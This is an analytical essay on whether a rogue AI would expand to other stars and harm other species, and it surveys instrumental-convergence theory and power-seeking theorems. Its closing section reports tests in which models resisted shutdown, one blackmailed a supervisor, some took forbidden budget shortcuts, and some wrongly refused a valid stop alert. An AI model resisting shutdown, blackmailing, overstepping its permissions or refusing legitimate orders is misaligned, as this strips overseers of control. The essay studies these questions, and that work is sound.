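# Would a Rogue AI That Destroyed Its Creators Spread to Other Worlds, and Would It Target Species Like Us?

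## What is the scenario, and what ideas does it rest on?

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence that pursues its own goals against its makers' wishes and that they can no longer stop. Most writing on the subject deals with the danger to the people who build it. A smaller body of work, scattered across philosophy, astronomy and AI safety, bears on whether the AI would afterwards spread to other stars, and what would happen to any living species it met.

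The scenario begins with a species, humanity or some other, that builds a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including science and strategy. The AI's goals differ from the ones its makers meant to give it, and they can neither correct it nor switch it off. It then destroys them, either on purpose or as a side effect of something else it does, and the mines, power stations and factories keep running under its direction. The scenario therefore requires machines that can already build and maintain other machines, because an AI that killed its makers while it still needed them to repair the power grid would soon stop running too.

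Saying that an AI "wants" an outcome means that it picks actions that tend to bring that outcome about, whether or not it has feelings. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues only as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses tax returns as an example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone has a "drive" to fill one out, but people do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of other things they care about.

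### Intelligence and goals

The scenario needs a mind that is brilliant at science but has goals its makers would find pointless or horrible. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal, which contradicts the common first reaction that anything so clever would know better. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and goals are the two axes of a graph, nearly every point on it is a possible agent. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

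Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent could have all of these skills and still be unmoved by moral reasons. So the thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, provided that a superb planner can lack that understanding. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which goals a superintelligence could have, not how likely each one is, though Bostrom does think an AI that only calculates pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

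Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, put the idea more plainly in Toronto in November 2026, saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are two very different things (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes this, calling stories about paperclip-making superintelligences highly unrealistic. It argues that intelligence is never so cleanly separate from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is a fair point about organisms, but it weakens the paperclip example more than the scenario, since an intelligence whose values centre on its own survival need not care about anyone else's. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects instead that nobody may simply assume a superintelligence would understand morality or human instructions so crudely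 that careless wording would send it wrong. This does not refute Bostrom, because an AI could understand an instruction without caring about its intent. The objection does bear on how often AIs would go rogue, which the orthogonality thesis does not address.

A strange goal, such as counting grains of sand, would not by itself make an AI dangerous. The argument that it would be dangerous rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some means, such as gaining resources and staying in existence. Bostrom argues from this claim that a superintelligence with no rivals would have reason to launch self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find at their destination. Its territory would expand as a rough sphere, at some fraction of the speed of light, until it filled the reachable universe, meaning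 all the galaxies that a traveller leaving now could ever reach, given that space is expanding. An AI might be an exception if its goal were satiable, meaning that it could fully meet the goal with limited resources and would gain nothing from having more.

### The silent sky

If expansion of this kind is possible, someone might already have done it. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that other civilisations seem likely, given the number of stars and planets, yet nobody has observed one. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who supposedly asked "where are they?" during a visit to Los Alamos.

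The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, lists nine steps from a suitable star system, through single cells, sex and animals with big brains, to a civilisation that colonises most of the visible universe. Humanity is at the eighth. Since none of the billion trillion stars in view seems to have produced a civilisation at the ninth, at least one step must be extremely hard. Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops nearly all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that visibly fills space. Nobody knows whether humanity has already passed the hard part or still faces it. Some writers suggest that AI is the filter.

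Hanson's paper also contains an early version of the danger to bystanders. Hanson writes that an expanding civilisation would spread outwards at near the speed of light, "easily overpowering any less developed life in the way". Hanson had humanity's own descendants in mind.

### Bailey's version of the fear

Mark Bailey, who heads a department at the US National Intelligence University, states the AI version of this fear most clearly in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023). In the paper, he urges American intelligence officers to take the long-term risks of AI seriously.

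The argument starts on Earth, where designers cannot fully explain what their AI systems do, and a system may develop goals that depart from the ones they built in. Bailey's example is a safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and pretended to have poor eyesight when the worker asked if it was a robot. According to the second species argument, advanced AI would amount to another intelligent species on the planet, and the last time that happened, the Neanderthals died out. Bailey uses two theses from Bostrom to answer the objection that machines lack the instinct for conquest that evolution gave animals. An AI's final goals need not resemble ours, and its instrumental goals would include power and resources, and pursuing these often leaves less for everyone else. An AI able to improve its own code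 would have reason to do so, and could quickly become superintelligent.

Bailey then extends the argument to other worlds in a single paragraph. If instrumental convergence is right, Bailey reasons, any intelligent agent would probably develop competitive sub-goals, so an AI from another star would behave much like one from Earth. It might look for resources elsewhere, "including Earth", so Bailey considers it unwise to signal our presence. Bailey concludes that the Great Filter may be another species' AI, now crossing the cosmos and "extinguishing any biological competitors who make themselves known".

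Bailey gives reasons for the part of the scenario set on Earth, taken mainly from Bostrom, but the part in space rests mostly on assumption. Bailey does not explain how an AI would travel between stars, or how much time and resources that would take. Bailey also does not explain why an AI seeking resources would want Earth in particular, when lifeless planets and asteroids are presumably much more common, or in what sense people on one planet would be "competitors" to an AI that spans many stars. Bostrom claims that many agents would share these instrumental goals across a wide range of situations, while Bailey goes further and claims that any intelligent agent would. Bostrom does describe probes filling much of the observable universe, but only where intelligent life does not already live, so the description does not cover the inhabited worlds in Bailey's scenario.

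Bailey's phrase about species that "make themselves known" conflates an AI's search for raw material with a search for rivals, though the two motives would lead it to different victims. An AI seeking raw material could find a planet's mass and a star's light whether or not anyone was broadcasting, so silence would help only if the AI were looking for rivals. Bostrom distinguishes the two motives in a footnote, saying that human beings might be threats to a superintelligence but are certainly physical resources.

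In remarks reproduced on the space blog Centauri Dreams, the astronomer Seth Shostak supposes instead that a machine would care only about matter and energy. Neither is especially plentiful here, he reasons, so it would go where there is more of both and have no interest in us.

### Creators and distant species

Both sides of that disagreement talk about "us" without saying whether we are the AI's creators or a distant species. The creators are the species that built the AI and shares its home planet, while a distant species lives around another star and had no part in building it. Humanity could be the creators of its own rogue AI or a distant species to someone else's.

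The arguments for danger are much stronger for the AI's creators than for a distant species. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that a misaligned superintelligence might do people great harm if they compete with it for resources or power, or if they become a resource or an obstacle. Creators meet all these conditions from the first day. They live among the machines the AI needs, may still be able to switch it off, and, having built one superintelligence, could build a second to fight it. None of this applies to a distant species, which may not know that the AI exists. By the time any probe arrives, the AI behind it could be thousands or millions of years old and have little to fear. A single species or inhabited planet is also tiny beside the stars and galaxies that an expanding AI could use.

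However, an AI might keep some faint regard for its creators even after everything else in its goals has gone wrong, because they will have trained it, probably on their own books and conversations, whereas nobody will have trained it to care about species around other stars.

For either kind of species there are four fates to keep apart:

- *Ignored.* The AI never comes, or it finds what it wants elsewhere, and the species carries on.
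- *Destroyed as a side effect.* The AI harvests the neighbourhood, taking apart planets or stars, or capturing their light, for energy and material. It might build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around a star that captures most of its light. A planet outside the swarm would freeze without anyone having touched it.
- *Attacked on purpose.* The species' death or defeat is the point of the action, because the AI expects trouble from it.
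- *Spared.* The AI has some reason to destroy the species, whether for its material or for safety, and leaves it alone anyway at some cost to itself.

For a long time, a species would be unable to tell whether the AI was ignoring it or sparing it. A species that the AI ignored would be safe only until the AI found a use for its star. Sparing a species would require some sort of preference, though perhaps a very weak one. A motive on which the AI would spend only a billionth or less of its resources might be enough if the thing to be saved were small enough.

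*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) distinguishes side effects from attacks by the source of the catastrophe. It could come from an AI's final goals, as when the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into paperclips, or from the means by which it seeks power, as when it wipes people out or enslaves them so that they cannot threaten it. The second kind requires victims who could threaten the AI, which is much more plausible for its creators than for species on other worlds.

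### Why people now ask in earnest

Some of the people closest to the technology now think the first step in the scenario, the loss of control, could happen within a few years. Paul Christiano helped to invent the method of training AI on human ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano began lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, published an interview the following week in which Christiano, speaking in a personal capacity, said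 the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%.

Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that in September Evan Hubinger, of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of this happening in the next ten years at 10% without proper safeguards, though he called current risks low. On 23 September, Yoshua Bengio told the United Nations Security Council that loss of control of AI is one of three global threats, along with catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

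These numbers are personal judgements, only about what would happen to an AI's creators, and they do not all describe the same event. Hubinger's figure is for extinction. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but the definition of a takeover allows for survivors, whereas the scenario here has none.

### From a story to a probability

To put a probability on a distant species' destruction, one has to take several questions in order, each on the supposition that the earlier ones have gone the AI's way. Once its makers are gone, does the AI still want more resources and protection? If it does, will it go beyond its home star, or will something make it stop? How fast can it travel and harvest, and will it arrive while the species is still there? On arrival, will it have a use for an inhabited planet, or a reason to fear the inhabitants? And if it has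 either, will some small motive hold it back? As a formula:

$$P(\text{destroyed}) = p_{\text{more}} \times p_{\text{spread}} \times p_{\text{arrive}} \times p_{\text{use or fear}} \times (1 - p_{\text{spare}})$$

The product of the five factors is about 0.33 if each is 0.8 and about 0.03 if each is 0.5, so someone can find every step of Bailey's story plausible and still think the whole unlikely. But the factors are not independent, because an AI's destruction of its makers is evidence about its motives. If it killed them for their planet's material, it probably wants a lot of material and no small motive restrained it, which should raise the later factors. The evidence for expansion is much weaker if it killed them only because they were about to switch it off.

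The formula starts from the assumption that a rogue AI exists. The danger to Earth from rogue AIs elsewhere also depends on how many have arisen close enough to reach us, and the main evidence on that comes from astronomy.

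## Why would an AI with almost any goal want more resources and protection?

The main argument that a rogue AI would seek more resources and protection even with its makers gone comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

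Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk about that paper, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will try to prevent that. It will also want to improve its own software, because an improvement helps it for the rest of its existence. But a careless change could alter its goals, which would be a disaster by its present standards, so it will want to understand itself, write its goals down clearly, and guard them. It will also want space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

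Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is more cautious. It holds that some things would help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five:

- *Self-preservation.* An agent with a goal that lies in the future can usually do more for it by being there.
- *Keeping its goals.* An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Bostrom thinks this matters more to software than survival does, since a program that can copy itself need not care which copy lasts.
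- *Better thinking.* Better reasoning usually means better decisions, although it can cost more than it is worth. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims around until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for life and digests part of its own brain.
- *Better technology.* With it, an agent gets more of what it values out of the same materials.
- *More resources.* Matter and energy are what an agent builds everything else from.

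*Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares seeking resources and protection to buying petrol. Drivers have different destinations, but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel.

The desire for resources matters most to whether an AI would spread to other worlds. Bostrom thinks an AI with no rivals would still want more resources, though it would lack the desire for status that often drives people to pile up wealth, because mature technology could turn raw matter into almost anything, including faster computers, backup copies and defences. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build stronger defences and computers that work out how to run the planet better. Once an AI had built one working self-replicating probe, further expansion would take little effort, so it might expand even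 if each new star were worth very little to it.

### A machine that only proves theorems

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an AI that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. The AI decides to turn the Earth into computers to help it search for a proof.

Suppose an AI wants only to prove as many theorems as possible. It has one data centre, which proves 1,000 theorems a year, and at the end of each year there is a one-in-ten chance that its operators switch it off for good. On average, it will run for ten years and prove 10,000 theorems. If it spends the first year building a second data centre and proves nothing that year, it will average nine years at 2,000 theorems a year, or 18,000 in total. If it doesn't build a second data centre but cuts the yearly risk of shutdown to one in a thousand, it will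 average a million. If it does both, it will average almost two million.

The AI in this example values surviving and owning things only as ways to get more theorems. Each also makes the other more valuable. The second data centre adds 8,000 theorems when shutdown is likely and almost a million when it is unlikely.

The conclusion depends on the numbers, though. If the yearly chance of shutdown were above one half, the AI would do better to start proving theorems at once than to spend a year building first. If it cared only about theorems proved by tonight, a second data centre would be useless. An AI that wanted just one proof and already had it might stop, because its goal would be fully met.

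Once the AI's operators are dead, they can no longer shut it down. It would still have reason to protect itself from accidents, the ageing of its star and possible rivals.

### Stripping a region the AI cares nothing about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to examine whether an AI would ignore places that mean nothing to it. The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the AI divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Actions can use up or produce resources, and the resources the AI holds determine which actions it can take next. At the end, the AI scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. It is indifferent to a region if that region gets the same score whatever happens there.

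The theorems are about what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that uses some resources but returns all of them and more. An example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later produce more. The first theorem applies to regions the agent is indifferent to. If a cheap lunch in such a region needs only resources that a best strategy leaves idle, then at least one best strategy takes something from the region. This result is weak because another, equally good strategy might leave the region alone.

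The next theorem is stronger. Let $u$ be the best score the agent can get from all the other regions without any help from this one. If the region's resources would allow it to do better than $u$, then every best strategy takes something from the region. The last theorem allows the agent to care a little. Let $\Delta u$ be the largest difference that the state of the region can make to the agent's score. The agent is certain to interfere if

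$$U(\text{other regions, with the extra resources}) > u + \Delta u$$

For an indifferent agent $\Delta u$ is zero, so any gain at all is enough.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" also includes a toy example called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to flip another bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives a region no weight, it burns every bit there, or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip. If it gives the region some weight, it still burns or sets to 1 nearly every bit. In both cases, anyone living there who valued the original pattern of bits loses it.

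In the remarks quoted earlier, Shostak expects machines to leave us alone because matter and energy are more plentiful elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares respond that an agent can take both supplies, so a region is safe only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields. They doubt that this is true of Earth, where each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. By the same reasoning, their agent trades with the inhabitants only as long as trade brings in more than force would.

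Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. The agent is a perfect maximiser that knows how its world works, and it stands outside that world, so the model handles self-preservation only clumsily. Other agents appear only as features of a region. The most important assumption for other worlds is that only the final state counts, so the agent could spend a million years stripping a planet and lose nothing by the delay unless it ran out of steps. A cheap lunch must also not take resources away from better uses, which is a real restriction on an AI whose probes could go to richer stars first.

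The condition with $\Delta u$ also applies differently to creators and distant species. The *extra* score from one more region has to exceed $\Delta u$. A planet's resources add a great deal to the score of an AI confined to that planet, but may add almost nothing for an AI that already holds a billion stars, so even a very small $\Delta u$ could remove the guarantee that the second AI interferes.

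The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds these theorems plausible but unsurprising. He writes that everyone already knew an agent that cares nothing for humanity will not treat it well, just as he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The designers presumably choose the weights in the Bit Universe, and they could give the human region a large one, which would lead the agent to move resources *into* that region. This is a fair objection to using the model as evidence that AIs will go rogue. It offers little reassurance to a distant species, because the AI's designers had no reason to give that species' region any weight.

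### How many goals favour power?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show what follows from a certain kind of goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to count how many goals make power useful. They use Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical description of an agent that moves between situations, called states, by choosing actions. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards, and an agent with $\gamma$ near 1 is very patient.

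They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state $s$ and a probability distribution $D$ over reward functions,

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent with goal $R$ can expect if it starts from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent cannot affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

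Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With $n$ such states one step away, its power is $n/(n+1)$, so the gains shrink quickly. Going from one option to two adds about 0.17, while going from 99 to 999 adds less than 0.01. An agent that already had all the options a galaxy offers would gain hardly any power, in this sense, from one more planet.

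The main theorems of Turner and colleagues are about "most" goals in a specific sense. They take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose a very patient agent must end up in one of three lasting states (off, A or B), which carry the rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being off gets the 3 in only two of the six possible orders, so in the other four the agent does best to stay on. With a thousand lasting states besides being off, only one order in 1,001 would favour shutdown. The theorems extend this kind of counting to far more complicated environments. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best for a patient player not to die straight away, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

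Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with the right symmetries, most goals are best served by avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. They only conjecture that, for very patient agents, most goals are also best served by gathering resources at other agents' expense. They add that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower others. They also note that designers try to choose good goals, so not all goals are equally likely in practice.

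Real AI systems are not optimal, and Turner later tried to drop the assumption that they are. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), written with Prasad Tadepalli, extends the results to "retargetable" decision-makers, which can be pointed at different outcomes by changing a setting. These include anything that chooses by the expected value of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that trained systems will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward, but only insofar as they actually optimise the reward they were trained on.

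Thorstad objects to counting states. His example replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can wander around in forever but never leave. In each of them it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Defenders of the theorem could reply that any sensible AI would see that the dream states are nearly all alike, but then they would have to give up counting states, and with it the reason for thinking that the AI would avoid being off. If they accept the result instead, designers could easily make an AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland.

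I think this is a serious problem for arguments that rest on the number of states, since that number depends on how someone divides up the world. It doesn't affect the case of the theorem-proving AI, which stays on because it can produce more theorems that way, whereas counting sheep produces none.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Bostrom reasons that agents will probably pursue resources because resources would be useful to them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that this does not follow. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many things, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, a superintelligence that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first.

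Gallow then tests the claim about pursuit mathematically. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He assumes that every possible world is equally likely to satisfy Sia, and that knowing how much Sia likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes another. In any single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing all the mines on the planet and the other is continuing a calculation.

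Random desires do produce some biases. When there are three or more acts to choose from, Sia leans slightly towards those with more predictable results. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias need not favour survival, because a new and disruptive agent may make the future less predictable by staying alive. Over a series of choices, Gallow also finds biases towards keeping the same desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such, and concludes that the biases he did find give at best weak support to Bostrom's fears.

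The even odds in a single choice are weaker evidence against an AI wanting resources than they seem, because people gather resources to use later, and a single choice has no later stage in which to use them. Suppose instead that Sia must pick one of two doors. The first leads to a fixed outcome, and the second leads to a room where Sia can choose among three others. If Sia's desires are random, the favourite of the four outcomes is behind the second door three times out of four. Gallow accepts this bias towards later choices, which is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, but argues that having more choices later is not the same as having more resources or power, although the two may overlap in particular decisions.

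Nearly all the desires in the random draw have no order, so Sia is as likely to prefer a world with 1,007 theorems to one with 1,008 as the other way round. The goals in the usual examples are more orderly, because more is always better, whether of theorems, digits of pi or paperclips. Training might well produce orderly goals too, since it rewards a system for doing more of something or doing it better. If so, Gallow has refuted the claim about almost any logically possible goal, but not the claim about goals where more is better.

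*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which also uses decision theory, takes a position between Gallow's and Bostrom's. It finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but cautions that we often can't tell which of an agent's options would give it more power unless we know what the agent wants. The idea is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. A rogue AI that has already destroyed its makers would be such an agent.

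### How much power, and at what price?

Even an agent that pursues power may not pursue much of it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that even if many agents would pursue power, neither set of theorems shows that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but do not usually wipe out every competitor, perhaps because they give at least a little weight to the welfare of foreigners.

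Thorstad also thinks the arguments describe an AI intelligent enough to defeat humanity but unable to understand why it shouldn't. Today's systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so proponents can't simply assume that a superintelligence wouldn't understand that disempowering humanity is wrong. They would have to argue that it would understand this but not care.

These are good reasons to doubt that AIs will go rogue by default. They have less force here because the scenario starts with an AI that has already destroyed its creators, so any scruples it had didn't stop it. But the point about degree still applies to what it does next. The AI might have wanted its own planet enough to kill for it without also wanting the next star, or it might have wanted only to stop its creators from interfering.

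### Does the AI need to be a maximiser?

All of these arguments concern agents that choose actions by looking ahead to the results. An ordinary chess program does not do this in the relevant sense, because it searches only through chess moves, which don't include stopping someone from unplugging it. For roughly this reason, the Dutch research group Responsible Intelligent Systems considers the whole idea misguided in its blog post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018).

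Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, raised a subtler version of this doubt in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), arguing that "goal-directed" is a vague term. Companies have good reason to build systems that get things done, but a system can do that by following sensible habits and rules, as a competent employee does, without searching through every possible plan for the one that leads to the best universe. The pressures that make AI more goal-directed in the everyday sense may never make it as goal-directed as the argument for catastrophe requires.

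Omohundro thinks that an AI able to rewrite itself would look for inconsistencies in its preferences and remove them, if doing so took few enough resources, until it behaved like a perfectly rational economic agent. His reason is that inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis will drive round in circles and never be better off by its own standards. But Bostrom notes that an agent loses little by keeping some inconsistencies if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them. Consistency alone also doesn't give an agent large ambitions, since someone can consistently want only a quiet life.

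Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that no real system could maximise perfectly. But they argue that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region of its resources, a powerful, near-perfect one would very likely do the same, provided it could work out how. This does not address Grace's doubt that AI systems will come close to maximising perfectly.

An AI that defeats a whole species and then keeps an industrial economy running can clearly make long plans and carry them out in the physical world. It is less clear whether all those plans serve a single goal. A species could also die in a war between automated armies that had no aim beyond the war. The machines left behind might repair themselves for centuries without ever spreading to other worlds.

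Another recent criticism is that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which *Philosophical Studies* has accepted. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. Once it has dropped the goal, it can no longer fail in this way with respect to that goal. If this is right, an AI's goals could drift over the long ages that expansion would take, and its early behaviour would be a poor guide to how it behaved later.

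I doubt this works against an agent that compares futures before it acts. Suppose the theorem-proving AI finds a button that would make it stop caring about theorems. Before pressing it, the AI can predict that doing so would lead to far fewer theorems, and theorems are still all it wants. Gallow, who is sceptical about most of Bostrom's list, agrees with him on this item. But an AI that wants to keep its goals may still drift from them by accident, especially if its copies are light years apart.

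### What is left of the claim

An AI will keep seeking more resources and protection if it makes plans about the world at large, is patient, gets more from new resources than it uses to acquire them, and has an open-ended goal, so that more is always at least slightly better. The claim that almost any intelligent agent would do this is too strong. An AI that gives some weight to whoever is living on those resources will weigh their loss against what it would gain.

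On its home planet, a rogue AI probably meets the condition that gaining resources takes little effort, because the mines and factories are already there. Among the stars, meeting it depends on self-replicating probes. The AI's patience also matters much more there. Bostrom argues that an AI that discounts the future at a steady rate would never stop finding it worthwhile to send another probe. It places very little value today on a launch in 100 million years, but it discounts the resources needed for that launch by the same factor.

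This is true up to a constant, as Bostrom says, but the constant may be very large. The AI spends resources on a probe at launch and gets nothing back until the probe has arrived and built something. If the AI discounts future returns by 1% a year, a return that takes 100 years is worth about 37% of its full value at launch, and one that takes 1,000 years is worth about 0.004%. After a 1,000-year wait, the new star would have to yield more than 20,000 times the resources spent on the probe to make the launch worthwhile. An AI that is only slightly impatient by human standards could therefore use up its own solar system and still have no reason to leave it.

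## Do today's AI systems seek resources or resist being stopped?

Experiments can partly answer whether real AI systems meet these conditions. Today's leading systems are language models, which companies train first on huge amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning, a process that strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. Many now work as agents, which can run commands on a computer as well as write answers. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups gave agents tasks and watched whether they tried to keep running when told to stop, or took money, computing power or permissions they had no right to.

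### Refusing to stop

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to work through a list of maths problems, fetching them one at a time. Partway through, each model learned that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this the most comprehensive test of its kind. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

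The main alternative explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had orders to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. A team at Google DeepMind told three leading models which order took priority and exactly how to shut down. None of them then resisted, even when they learned that a more capable system would replace them. They also complied every time when the shutdown order came after they had submitted their answers. A strong drive to survive should have caused resistance in both cases.

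People who worry about instrumental convergence can reply that ambiguity doesn't explain the result away. A model that resists shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing on a small scale what Omohundro's chess robot would do. People still dispute where the goal comes from. If it comes from the instructions and disappears when the task ends, another instruction can override it. A goal that persisted between tasks would be much harder to override, but the maths test gives no sign of one.

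Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task in which nobody would have been harmed, and that Grok 4 accounts for most of the problem. He thinks most of the results for the other twelve models might count against widespread resistance. That view gives too little weight to o3 and GPT-5, which resisted about nine times in ten unless told not to.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, found refusals with a different cause. They had seven models maintain a Linux computer, ten tasks at a stretch, and sometimes sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its work. The alert carried the correct verification code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message instead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts, reasoning that an impostor must have stolen the code. Misplaced suspicion is a plausible explanation, since companies train agents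 to ignore malicious instructions that outsiders slip into their work, but a model that refused would still have kept running in a real emergency.

More dramatic tests are harder to interpret. In a widely discussed test from 2025, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown. But the model was trained on human writing, including many thrillers, and may have simply continued the scenario as a typical thriller would.

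In University of California research reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to keep *other* models running. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying the human instinct to protect loved ones and strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Instrumental convergence doesn't obviously predict this behavior, because rescuing another model usually doesn't help a model complete its own task.

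### Taking more than the job needs

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to test models without dramatic or ambiguous scenarios. Their seven tasks resemble ordinary office work, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget is too small. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which most versions of the task forbade. In the budget task, the shortcut was to move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Ten models did every task under eight sets of conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

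Models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the rules clearly forbade it and the official procedure worked. This rose to 37 of 210 when the researchers made the official procedure impossible to complete. Telling models that success was critical made no difference.

Two versions of each task allowed the shortcut, but it helped with the task in only one of them. Models took it in about 8% of runs in that version and about 0.5% in the other. They usually tried the proper route first. In one run of the budget task, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, took the credits from another team, and wrote that finance would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

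The rates in the Linux experiment were similarly low. Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking as trying to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task requires. An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40. The corrected rates ranged from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before this correction, the judge's rates were about 0.9% for acquiring resources and 0.3% for self-preservation. The judge could detect power-seeking, since it caught every run in which the researchers had ordered a model to seek power. Some of Gemini's score was probably due to confusion, because the model could see a list of upcoming tasks and would start on the next one before anyone had given it instructions.

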